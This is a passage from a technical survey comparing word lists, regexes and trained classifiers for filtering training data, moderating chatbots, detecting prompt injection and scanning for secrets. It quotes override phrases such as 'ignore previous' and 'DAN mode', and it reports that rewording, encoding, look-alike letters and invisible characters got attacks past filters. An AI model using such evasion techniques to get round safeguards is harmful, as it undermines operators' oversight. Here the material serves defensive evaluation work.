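|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The gap exists partly because a word's offensiveness depends on who uses it. The list included a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves. The auditors also noted that hateful text often contains no listed word, and recommended that developers stop using blocklists to build training sets from the web.

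The dialect figures are estimates, because the model was trained on tweets and may misjudge longer web pages. African American English makes up only 0.07% of pages in C4, and the published removal rates imply that restoring the pages the word list removed would raise this to about 0.11%. Most of the shortage must therefore come from the original web crawl, other cleaning steps or the way the model assigns dialects.

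In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared word lists with trained classifiers on the same text. They took five samples from a 2024 web crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of people who appear in Wikidata, a public database. They removed every sentence that a filter flagged and counted how many mentions each group lost. The "postcolonial" group covers people born in formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

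| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |

The C4 list removed several times as much as any classifier. One of its five most frequent matches was "dick", which is also a man's first name, although the study does not count how often the word was used that way. "Married to" was among the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list, which is meant to contain hate speech. Counting the matches for each entry would have exposed this problem.

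The classifiers removed less text, but two of them removed it more unevenly across groups of people. FastText removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men, whereas the C4 list removed them at less than twice the rate. Part of the difference reflects the sentences' content, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed. Low removal rates also don't prove that the classifiers were accurate. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not check which of the removed sentences were harmful, and profanity-check also removed only about 36% of the sentences that FastText removed.

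### Word lists for dangerous topics

Developers still use word lists on training data when they would rather lose harmless documents than keep dangerous ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a list for removing stories and essays about AI turning against people, with entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The list was meant to catch all 230 labelled examples while discarding less than 10% of the training data. It also caught articles about software, ecology and military affairs. Because the labelled examples guided the choice of words, catching all of them would be weak evidence that the list catches essays that use other words.

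O'Brien and colleagues built a biology blocklist that, used alone, removed 9.36% of documents in the final stage of training. Adding a classifier to review the matches reduced this to 4.96%, because it classified nearly half of the matched documents as harmless.

A word list may add little when a good classifier already checks every document. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compiled names associated with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and scored each document by the density of those names. This took the least compute of the methods they tried at Anthropic. Adding it to a trained classifier did not consistently improve the balance between removing dangerous knowledge and preserving ordinary science, perhaps because the classifier had already found most of the documents that contained those names.

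### Keyword rules for harmful requests

A chatbot's operator might try to improve on the C4 list by choosing phrases that only attackers use. Maiorano (2026) tested this in June in *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*. The study's software runs simulated attacks on an AI system and, for each one that succeeds, writes a rule to find similar attacks in the system's logs. The first rules for jailbreaks listed typical phrases such as "DAN mode" (from "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak) and "developer mode".

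Maiorano then ran the rules on 50 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests that had not been used to write the rules. The rules matched none of them. AdvBench consists of plain requests, such as one for a guide to identity theft, and people who ask directly have no need to mention DAN. The phrases were specific enough to avoid false alarms on 100 harmless log entries, but they covered only one style of attack.

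For the second version, Maiorano added 19 terms for harmful subjects, such as "phishing" and "malware", and two regexes that match a verb of making or doing near a harmful object. The table shows how these rules performed, first in a simple test program and then in a working log-search system.

| Test | Harmful AdvBench prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original phrases | 0 of 50 | About 0% |
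| With new terms and regexes, test program | 31 of 50 | 4 of 26 |
| With new terms and regexes, log-search system | 15 of 50 | 2 of 26 |

One of the four harmless prompts asked for an explanation of phishing to help train employees. Another asked about the history of computer viruses in the 1990s. Maiorano suggests adding exceptions for education and journalism, but an attacker can also claim to be training employees.

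If one request in 100 were harmful, the rates from the test program would give a precision of about 4%. The true figure would probably be higher, because Maiorano chose some of the 26 harmless prompts to resemble attacks.

The recall of 31 in 50 is also generous, because Maiorano wrote the new rules after seeing the old ones fail on AdvBench. HarmBench, a second public collection with a wider range of subjects, is a fairer test. In the log-search system, the rules caught 7 of 50 HarmBench prompts, compared with 15 of 50 from AdvBench.

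Maiorano blames the fall from about 30 matches to 15 on the log-search system, which did not accept the `\b` marker for the edge of a word, so a conversion step deleted it. This explanation seems incomplete, because a pattern without word edges normally matches more text. Case sensitivity may also have contributed, since the new system distinguished capital letters in some searches and AdvBench prompts tend to begin with a capitalised verb. Whatever the cause, an operator who tests a rule in one program and runs it in another may get half the recall.

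### What rewording does to a phrase filter

A phrase filter that catches an attack can miss the same attack when the attacker rewords it. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (June 2026) built a filter from eight regexes for expressions such as "ignore previous" and "repeat above". It blocked every jailbreak and every attempt to extract the system prompt in a small initial set of attacks, but only 6 of the 60 attacks in a larger set.

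Maiorano then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reword each of the 60 attacks five times, keeping its purpose but avoiding the original trigger words. The filter blocked 5 of the 300 new versions. Among the 28 original attacks of types the filter was meant to stop, it had blocked 6 (21%), compared with 5 of their 140 rewordings (under 4%). The instruction to avoid trigger words made a drop almost inevitable, but an attacker can give any chatbot the same instruction. Misspelling or encoding the words can have a similar effect.

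In the same study, Maiorano placed Gemini behind the eight-regex filter. The combination blocked as many attacks as the filter alone, 6 of 60 originals and 5 of 300 rewordings. Maiorano concludes that Gemini's safety training added nothing measurable on this set.

The experiment can't compare the two, because Maiorano never tested Gemini without the filter. Maiorano also counted an attack as blocked only if the system returned a fixed refusal phrase or an error code, so a refusal in Gemini's own words counted as a successful attack. The identical numbers may therefore mean only that Gemini didn't use the expected phrase.

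### Classifiers react to trigger words too

Like rules, classifiers can block harmless text because of the words in it. Training rewards a model for using any feature that separates attacks from harmless text, and in many attack datasets the word "ignore" does this quite well. The model can then learn something close to a word list, which nobody can read the way they can read a written rule.

Two tests from 2024 measure this. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that use alarming words innocently, such as "kill" for ending a computer process. Its 200 unsafe prompts would expose a filter that approved everything, though *Safety for Whom?* (2026) does not count them in its over-refusal score.

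The other test, NotInject, is for prompt injection detectors. Li and Liu (2024) built it for *InjecGuard* by comparing how often words occur in attacks and in ordinary requests, then having a model write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the typical attack words. The four open-source detectors they tried each flagged more than 40% of these sentences. One of them classified "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an attack. A commercial detector and a general safety model made far fewer of these mistakes but also missed more attacks.

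Li and Liu found a way to identify the words that a classifier wrongly treats as signs of an attack. They ran their own detector on every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time. None of these is an attack by itself, so any that the detector flagged was a trigger. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing the triggers and added them to the training data. The new detector averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary text and NotInject.

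Newer models do better on these tests. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its model wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, or 12 of 250. A word list that included "kill" would flag every prompt containing the word. On NotInject, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false positives for two guard models, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma. Others still flagged more sentences when there were more trigger words. Granite flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, and Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%.

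The problem may persist despite these low rates. ShieldGemma is designed to detect harmful content in general, so it is less likely than an injection detector to flag the word "ignore". On *TRACE* (2026), a different benchmark that compares 18 guard models, the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. The NotInject sentences have also been public since 2024, so developers could have trained on them or on similar text.

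Newer tests use more varied harmless text. *CAPTURE* (2025) places trigger words in requests about subjects such as films or share prices. Shire and Kim's benchmark includes 872 harmless prompts about security and AI from public collections, and another 600 harmless prompts that the researchers wrote to resemble attacks. They ran their keyword rules and several classifiers on the same material, which allows a direct comparison of both kinds of error.

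| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless security-related prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword and regex rules | 3.5% | 23% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 37% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 42% | 18% |
| ProtectAI | 86% | 22% |
| Shire and Kim's best trained detector | About 99% | 38% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 80% |

The defense of rules is therefore partly right, because replacing a word list with a classifier does not guarantee fewer false alarms on this kind of text. Four of the five classifiers in the table flagged between 15% and 38% of the harmless prompts, and DeBERTa-PI flagged most of them. But ProtectAI flagged about the same share of harmless prompts as the rules while catching roughly 25 times as many attacks.

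The second column describes text chosen to cause errors, so ordinary users would see far fewer false alarms. The three detectors that Shire and Kim trained flagged between 1% and 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, compared with 38% to 47% of harmless security-related ones. A recipe service could probably tolerate such a detector, but at a company that sells security training, it would block customers' normal questions.

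Raising the threshold does not fix these errors. In one training run, Shire and Kim's best detector gave 32% of the harmless security-related prompts a score of 0.9 or more, so a threshold of 0.9 would still flag them. They tried every threshold for all three of their detectors, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging 10% or less of the harmless prompts from public collections. The lowest average false-positive rate for any detector was about 23%.

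Shire and Kim also retrained two of the detectors with extra harmless examples full of attack vocabulary. This almost eliminated false alarms on prompts they had written themselves, but many remained on prompts from public collections. The extra examples worked much like an exception list, since they helped mainly with the kinds of text the researchers had thought of. Examples from an operator's own traffic might do better, but Shire and Kim did not test this.

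### Where a short word list still makes sense

A word list is reliable when the operator objects to the word itself, whatever the sentence means. A simple check is to imagine the word in a quotation, in a complaint and in somebody's name. If the operator would still want to block it in all three, a rule is enough, and a classifier would only add cost and uncertainty.

A short list of slurs can pass this check on a chatbot's output. A bank's customer service assistant has no reason to write a racial slur, and if the rule makes a mistake, the system can generate another answer. The same list works badly on input, where it would stop a customer from quoting abuse they received from an employee. It would also be a poor filter for training data, as the C4 audit showed.

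The list should contain only words with no other common meaning, which excludes more words than one might expect. In 2011, security software at a council in Dudley, in the English Midlands, flagged a councillor's email for profanity because it mentioned a local meatball dish whose name is also an anti-gay slur. Each entry should match only whole words, so plurals and other forms need their own entries.

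Pattern rules work even better for a company's own product terms, because the company chooses them. It may want to stop its chatbot from mentioning an unreleased product or a brand name it has lost the right to use. A rule can find an invented name such as "Veltrona" with almost no false alarms. If the internal name is "Falcon", the rule will also block answers about birds, so a company that expects to filter its project names should avoid ordinary words. The rule blocks only the name, so the chatbot could still reveal that a cheaper model is coming in March.

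Lists of known attack phrases are also precise on ordinary text, as Shire and Kim's rules and Maiorano's first set both showed. An operator can use such a list to stop people who paste well-known jailbreaks from the internet, as long as it doesn't rely on the list to stop anyone else. Even this use needs care on a service where people discuss AI security, because customers will paste the same jailbreaks to ask how they work.

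## Handling misspelled, encoded and foreign-language text

A pattern rule matches characters by the numbers computers use to store them. The Latin letter "c" is stored as 99, and the Cyrillic letter "с", which looks the same, is stored as 1089. A rule for the word "scope" therefore misses the word when it is spelled with the Cyrillic letter.

Normalisation, the usual fix, converts text to a standard form before the rule runs. It undoes most accidental changes, such as those from copying text out of a PDF, and some deliberate ones. It can't undo rewording or translation, and each step has a drawback.

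### One word through five steps

| Text that arrives | Step that recovers "scope" |
|---|---|
| SCOPE | Case folding |
| ｓｃｏｐｅ (wide letters used in East Asian text) | Compatibility normalisation |
| "scope" with an invisible character in the middle | Removing invisible characters |
| ѕсоре (Cyrillic letters) | Replacing look-alikes |
| c2NvcGU= (Base64) | Decoding |
| scoep | None |
| alcance (Spanish for "scope") | None |

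Case folding replaces capitals with lowercase letters and expands a few letters, so German "Straße" matches "STRASSE". A rule for "AIDS" that ignores case can match "hearing aids". Folding also corrupts case-sensitive access tokens, and a folded GitHub token would fail its checksum.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character its number, contains many variants of the same letter. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines a conversion called NFKC that replaces these variants with the ordinary character. It converts the wide letters in the table and the joined "ﬁ" that PDFs often contain. It leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged, because Unicode treats a Cyrillic "с" as a different letter from the Latin "c".

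NFKC also turns 2⁵ into 25, and the Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly. It changes nothing in plain English and most program code. For other text, the safest course is to normalise a copy, run the rules on that, and give the model the original. The software for cleaning up scanned books in *Institutional Books* (2026) uses its most heavily normalised copy only to find duplicate passages and never stores it. A filter that checks a chatbot's answer as it arrives in pieces should join them before normalising, because an accent at the start of one piece may belong to the last letter of the previous one.

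Text can contain invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces, which mark where a line may break, and joiners and non-joiners, which control how neighbouring letters connect. Any of these inside "scope" prevents a match, and NFKC does not remove them. Deleting them all repairs English text but damages text in other languages. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names of" without it. In Sinhala, the name of Sri Lanka looks wrong without its joiner. The standard advises systems that permit joiners in usernames and similar identifiers to do so only where the language needs them. A filter could apply the same principle by deleting invisible characters only between Latin letters.

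### Finding look-alike letters

To compare strings by appearance, the Unicode Consortium defines a "skeleton", which a program computes in four steps:

1. Separate accented letters into a letter and an accent.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with the standard look-alike given in a table.
4. Separate any accented letters again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal. The skeleton of "scope" is "scope" whether the letters are Latin or Cyrillic. If the text may contain Hebrew or Arabic, the program first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen. A filter can store the skeletons of its listed words, but it must recompute them when the table changes.

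The method suits short names, such as usernames and web addresses, but according to the standard it can match too much. The table maps the digit 1 to the letter l, so the test card number 4111 1111 1111 1111 becomes "4lll llll llll llll" and a rule for card numbers no longer matches it. The table also maps m to "rn", so a filter that lists "bum" would also flag "burn". Operators should therefore not run rules for numbers and tokens on skeletons.

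The order of the steps also matters, and running NFKC before the look-alike table avoids conflicts between the two. For example, the long s in old books, "ſ", looks like an f, so the look-alike table turns "ſcope" into "fcope", while NFKC turns it into "scope". A blog post by paultendo, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counts 31 such conflicts among roughly 6,565 entries.

A short, hand-picked table may work better than the full Unicode table. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tests both on nine detectors of AI-written text. The full table removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the short one. But the full table failed to restore the detectors' accuracy, and it raised false alarms on ordinary human writing for four of the nine, while the short table raised none. The full table likely does worse because it also rewrites ordinary letters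 and digits, so even clean text reaches the detector in an unusual form.

A filter can also flag words that mix alphabets, without trying to repair them. This catches "paypal" spelled with a Cyrillic "а", but not "ѕсоре", which is entirely Cyrillic. Flagging every Cyrillic word that resembles a Latin one would catch that too, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary Russian text.

### Decoding and scanning again

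Base64 converts each group of three bytes into four characters. In plain English text each letter takes one byte, so the encoded form of a word depends on where in a group it begins.

| Letters before "scope" in its group | Characters that always appear |
|---|---|
| 0 | c2NvcG |
| 1 | Njb3Bl |
| 2 | zY29wZ |

YARA, a tool malware analysts use to write pattern rules, and its newer version, YARA-X, can search for all three forms of a string, but only if the string is fixed. YARA cannot combine Base64 search with a regex, whole-word matching or case-insensitive matching. The encoded form of "Scope" begins "U2NvcG", so the first row of the table would not match it. A GitHub token has too many possible values for anyone to list their encoded forms.

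Decoding first is simpler. The program looks for runs of characters that could be Base64, decodes them, and applies its ordinary rules to the result. One set of rules then covers every alignment and every combination of capitals.

Encoded secrets are common, and many are probably accidental, because some configuration files store credentials in Base64. Amazon's access keys begin with "AKIA", which becomes "QUtJQ" in Base64 when it falls at the start of a three-byte group. Leon, in *Secret Scanning Encoded and Archived Data*, searched GitHub for those five characters and got more than 4,000 results. Most were not valid keys, but many were live. The search covered only one of the three possible alignments, so it could miss keys that begin at the second or third byte of a group.

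Several secret scanners now decode text, some only when the operator asks. Leon describes TruffleHog's decoders, and Mondoo's *Decoding and Validating Secrets* describes xgrep's. The other scanners in the table are Gitleaks and GitHub's.

| Scanner | What it decodes | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| TruffleHog | Base64, UTF-16, escaped Unicode, compressed archives | Yes |
| GitHub | Base64, for some types of token | Yes |
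| Gitleaks | Base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding | No |
| xgrep | Base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding, gzip | No |

CredSweeper decodes Base64, repeatedly if necessary. Truffle Security's *2026 March* (2026) announced an HTML decoder for TruffleHog's enterprise edition, because workplace tools such as Confluence and Teams can split a secret across formatting tags.

GitHub began detecting Base64-encoded tokens in February 2025 with four of its own token types (GitHub, 2025), and added tokens from other companies that October (GitHub, *Secret scanning detects Base64-encoded secrets and more*, 2025). According to GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns*, the scanner recognises the Base64 form of an ordinary Anthropic API key but not of an Anthropic administrator's key. A company that runs an older version of GitHub on its own servers may have no Base64 detection, since GitHub's *About secret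 scanning patterns* page for one such version marks every token as unsupported.

Decoded text can contain more encoded text, so a scanner has to decode repeatedly, up to a set limit. Base64 text gets shorter each time it is decoded, but a small compressed archive can expand until it fills a computer's memory. KeyHog, another scanner, limits the depth, the number of decoded pieces and their total size, and logs a warning when it reaches the limit on pieces or size. A filter in front of an agent should hold back anything it could not finish decoding, because it has not checked the remaining content.

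Decoding can also create false matches, since many ordinary strings are valid Base64. Gitleaks reduces these by decoding only strings of at least 16 characters and keeping only results made of printable characters. A random 16-character string decodes to printable characters about once in 150,000 tries, compared with about once in 380 for an eight-character string. The minimum length suits access tokens better than words, which are often too short when encoded. For example, Gitleaks would not decode "c2NvcGU=" ("scope") on its own.

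All these steps take little computing time. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a rule filter that decodes seven encodings and runs each of its 93 regexes on four versions of the text, for 372 checks per message. Regexes are so fast that the extra checks would take negligible time compared with a model call. The larger drawback is that every extra version gives each rule another chance to match harmless text.

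### Misspelled words

None of the five steps repairs "scoep", but a filter can catch it by accepting any word one change away from a listed word. A change means adding, deleting or replacing one letter, or swapping two. If "scope" is listed, the filter also accepts "score", "scone" and "slope". No ordinary word is that close to an invented product name such as "Veltrona", so approximate matching works well for long, unusual names and badly for short, common words.

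Some filters also replace digits that resemble letters and shorten repeated letters, which turns both "sc0pe" and "scooope" into "scope". But replacing digits can turn "100" into "loo", so a filter should also check the original text and use the altered versions only to match words.

A trained model can often recognise a misspelled word from its context, as Qwen did with misspelled personal data in the tests by Zafar and Nowaczyk. Informal spelling also seems to have only a small overall effect on a modern moderation model's decisions. *Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026) applies a 2024 OpenAI moderation model to 18,373 English, Korean and Vietnamese sentences, first as people wrote them and then in standard spelling. The decision changed for 385 sentences, or 2.1%, though that is a large number compared with the roughly 1,290 sentences flagged in their original form. The published rates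 imply that standard spelling added roughly 250 flags and removed roughly 140. The test compares the model's decisions only with each other, so it can't show which were right.

### Disguised text and learned classifiers

Classifiers also need normalisation. A look-alike or invisible character makes a language model split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens. *NormDetect* (2026) measures the effect on a detector of AI-written text whose threshold is set for a false positive rate of 0.1%.

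| Text | Recall before normalisation | Recall after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.5% | Unchanged |
| With look-alike letters | 4.2% | 56.3% |
| With invisible characters | 2.0% | 62.0% |

Disguised text usually causes a pattern rule to miss a match, but it can cause a classifier to produce false positives as well as misses. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, invisible characters raised one detector's false positive rate on human writing to 98.5%. Cleaning the text brought the rate back to 1.0% and restored 97% of the documents exactly. Without this cleaning, a writer whose software inserts such characters could be falsely accused.

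The stage at which an operator normalises text can affect a detector's robustness. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports that normalising the training data made a detector less robust because it removed the disguised examples the model could learn from. The final detector is trained on raw text and normalises text only in use. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) also supports training on raw text, since classifiers trained on both plain and disguised Korean insults generally did better than those trained on only one kind.

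Few studies test rules and classifiers on the same altered text. On messages that mixed two languages, Zafar and Nowaczyk measured an F1 of 0.817 for Qwen, 0.731 for Presidio and 0.660 for spaCy's name model alone, so Presidio's rules helped but it still scored below Qwen. Shire and Kim's comparison covers only English. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), whose prompt injection data covers four languages, 75 hand-written regexes had 99.2% precision and 14.1% recall. Cleaning the text cannot raise recall much when most attacks use phrases the regexes don't cover.

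### Rules in other languages

Rules that match fixed formats work across languages, because a GitHub token looks the same in a Thai message as in an English one. Context words differ between languages, so a rule that looks for "card" near a number needs that word translated into every language it covers. Some languages also have their own digits. The regex `[0-9]` misses Arabic-Indic digits, and NFKC normalization does not convert them, so the filter needs a separate step that replaces each one with its ASCII equivalent.

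National identifiers need their own patterns too. The system in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) has separate regexes and model prompts for each of its 13 combinations of language and country. Most of the earlier benchmarks that *REDACT* (2026) reviews cover only English. AI4Privacy, one of the exceptions, covers 23 languages, but its texts come from templates, which limits their variety. *REDACT* introduces a benchmark with 51 types of personal data in 25 languages.

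Word lists transfer much less well, partly because words change form. In Finnish, "house" is "talo", but "in the house" is "talossa" and "from the house" is "talosta". Finnish nouns have about 15 cases, in singular and plural. A whole-word rule for "talo" misses nearly all of these forms, and a rule for any word that starts with "talo" also matches "talous", which means "economy".

Whole-word matching also depends on spaces, which Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put between words. The Japanese for "Tokyo Metropolis", 東京都, contains 京都, which means "Kyoto", so a filter that searches for 京都 also blocks 東京都. Whole-word matching is the usual fix for this Scunthorpe problem, but here it first needs a program that divides text into words, and such programs make mistakes, especially with slang. Thai text sometimes includes zero-width spaces at word breaks, so deleting them removes useful information.

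A word can also be harmless in one language and offensive in another. The Swedish word for "end" is "slut", and the Danish word for "speed" is "fart". Removing accents creates more collisions. In Spanish, it turns "año" ("year") into "ano" ("anus"). An operator can detect the language first and then use a word list for that language, but a message of two or three words gives a language detector little evidence.

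Lists for small languages tend to be short, because few people are available to write them and the operator may employ nobody who can check them. An unchecked rule can also raise false alarms for years. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tests a scanner that protects AI agents making payments. The scanner's pattern for Hebrew commands flagged two ordinary policy documents in a set of 50 harmless texts. A Hebrew reader could have found that error by running the rule on a few shops' returns policies.

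### How well learned filters transfer

A trained filter can sometimes work in a language for which it had no labelled examples, because its underlying model was trained on text in many languages. *CREST* (2025) relies on this, grouping 100 languages by similarity and training a classifier on safety data translated into only 13 of them. A word list written for those 13 languages could not cover the other 87 in the same way.

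However, transfer is often incomplete. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, reports that every family of guard model scored highest in English. The best reached an F1 of 98.56 in English, but the study warns that such scores can mislead readers about performance in languages with less training data. One explanation, from *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), is that a model may understand a language well without having been trained to tell harmful from harmless text in it.

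That study's own test covers 17 languages and measures false alarms and misses separately, which operators need because a filter could fail in Polish by blocking too much or too little. But both the test and the model's multilingual training data are translated from English, so a good score does not show that the filter would recognise an insult that exists only in Polish.

Harmful requests sometimes succeed more often in English than in languages with little training data. This was true of 22 of the 61 configurations of commercial models in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which analyses 1.9 million responses in ten languages. The paper covers the models' own refusals, not separate filters, but the result is a reason to test each language rather than assume that safety scores are highest in English.

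A Japanese study shows how easily such a measurement can mislead. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi built filters for a chatbot that answers questions about export controls. The filters reject questions on other subjects before they reach an expensive model. Each filter converts a question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The first kind averages the embeddings of 86 permitted questions in Japanese and rejects any question whose embedding is too far from the average. The second is a classifier trained on those 86 questions and 86 unrelated ones.

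The researchers then translated 34 unrelated questions into English. The table shows the share that each filter refused, by embedding model.

| Embedding model | Distance from average | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese BERT | 100% | 100% |
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 79% | 97% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 100% | 97% |
| bge-m3 | 82% | 97% |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 100% | 100% |

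Rzepka and colleagues rightly conclude that operators should test the particular model they use. They also conclude that the strongest multilingual models transfer well, but the evidence for this is weaker because every question in the English test deserved refusal. A filter that refused all English would score 100%, and the Japanese-only model's perfect score suggests that it did something close to that. The test would also need permitted questions in English to show transfer.

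Refusing everything unfamiliar may still be acceptable for this chatbot. Its filter allows only what its rules permit, so it refuses text in a language the rules don't cover, which annoys the user but does little harm. A blocklist would let that text through.

### Accidents and determined evaders

Most altered text has an innocent cause. PDF software joins letters, Japanese keyboards produce wide digits, and people decorate their posts. *Data interference* (2025), a study of text collections used in linguistics, gives examples of the word "love" spelled with look-alike characters. Ordinary software and habits keep producing the same few changes, so a fixed series of steps undoes most of them.

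Someone trying to get past a filter can switch to another disguise when one fails. The payment scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* caught look-alike characters, invisible characters and wide letters, but it missed instructions in Base64 or URL encoding. The study recommends decoding such text before scanning it, but did not test combinations of encodings. An evader can also change the words along with the characters. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, cleaning the text restored detection to at least 86% of its normal level when the attack used only look-alike characters. When the attack also swapped words, the figure was as low as 16% for some detectors. Normalisation also does not undo rewording, which defeated Maiorano's phrase filter.

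Learned filters have their own weaknesses. Rzepka and colleagues put export-control terms in front of unrelated Japanese questions. The trained classifier with the strongest embedding model refused 98% of the questions with one term, but only 51% of those with five. The distance filter refused all the five-term questions when it used the same embedding model, but only 9% when it used a different one.

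An operator can also use the disguise as evidence. Without working out what the writer meant, a program can detect that a word mixes alphabets, or that a message contains an encoded block it cannot read, and send the message for a slower check. This is useful only where ordinary users rarely produce such text. A block of Base64 is suspicious in an English-language chat about restaurant bookings, but programmers routinely paste such blocks into coding assistants.

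## Auditing and predicting what a filter will do

People often defend pattern rules as "deterministic", even where a classifier catches more. The word can refer to four properties, and a filter can have one without the others.

| Property | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Repeatable: the same input gives the same output | Send a message twice and compare the decisions |
| Predictable: a person can work out the result in advance | Show someone the rule, or the model's documentation, and ask what will happen to a message |
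| Explainable: someone can name the cause of a decision | Remove the supposed cause from the message and see whether the decision changes |
| Contained: a change has a known, limited effect | Run old messages through both versions and look for changes that nobody intended |

Rules have a real advantage on the last three, which shrinks as the rules multiply. They have little or none on repeatability.

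### Repeatability

A regex gives the same result every time the same software runs it, but changing the software can change the result. Maiorano's keyword rules lost half their recall when they moved to another program. A trained classifier also gives the same result every time if the operator freezes the model and the software and hardware that run it.

A language model's output is harder to reproduce, even at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most likely next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that asking a large open model the same question 1,000 times at this setting produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

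The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

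Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. An operator that runs its own LLM judge can accept the slowdown, but a customer of a hosted model usually has to use what the provider offers.

A judge's verdict can vary between identical runs, though it has less room to vary than an essay because it is much shorter. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four hosted judges compare the quality of two answers, running each judge ten times at temperature zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. For safety judgments, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that identical runs disagreed on 0.7% to 6.8% of cases. Majority voting helps but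 requires repeated runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 runs.

Hosted models are also harder to audit because the provider can withdraw them. Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison when an older Gemini model became unavailable on the platform during the study. An operator can still run a regex from 2021, but can't rerun a disputed decision once the model that made it is withdrawn.

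### Working out the result in advance

Anyone who can read the regex for Acme keys, `acme_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}`, can tell that it will never flag a message shorter than 41 characters and will miss a key with a space in the middle. These conclusions hold for messages nobody has written yet, although how long a regex takes to run can be harder to predict than its result. Someone has to run a neural classifier on a message to find out how it will classify the message, and that result is a poor guide to the result for the next one.

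Published accuracy figures don't help predict how a classifier will label an individual message either. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 models that performed about as well as a published one. On 34% of test texts, at least two of the 35 disagreed. For a second type of classifier, with 16 models kept, the figure was 24%. The human annotators had all agreed on how to label some of these texts.

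The 34% figure overstates the disagreement an operator would notice, because one dissenting model is enough to count a text as disputed. Training more models can raise the figure but never lower it. On average, two of the 35 models disagreed on 8.3% of texts. The test sets were also hard, with the published model scoring between 58% and 83%, so models would probably agree more often on ordinary posts. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which concerns predictions of reoffending, likewise argues that worst-case figures may greatly overstate disagreement among equally good models.

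Systems from different developers differ more. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven moderation systems the same artificial sentences. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score was 0.417 from OpenAI's moderation service and 0.943 from Mistral's. The scores are not on a common scale, so part of that gap would disappear once each operator chose its own threshold. But verdicts also differ: the safety judges that Weng and colleagues tested agreed on 63% to 88% of cases, depending on the pair. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found low agreement between judges given the same text.

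Rule sets written by different people also disagree, as the secret scanners that Basak and colleagues compared did, but someone can read two rule lists side by side and find the entry that accounts for a difference. When two neural classifiers disagree, the most practical response is to treat the disagreement as a warning. An operator can train a few models from different seeds and send the texts they disagree on to a person.

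### Naming the cause of a decision

When a rule blocks a message, the matched text is the cause, and removing it will let the message through unless another rule also matches. A filter should therefore log every match instead of stopping at the first.

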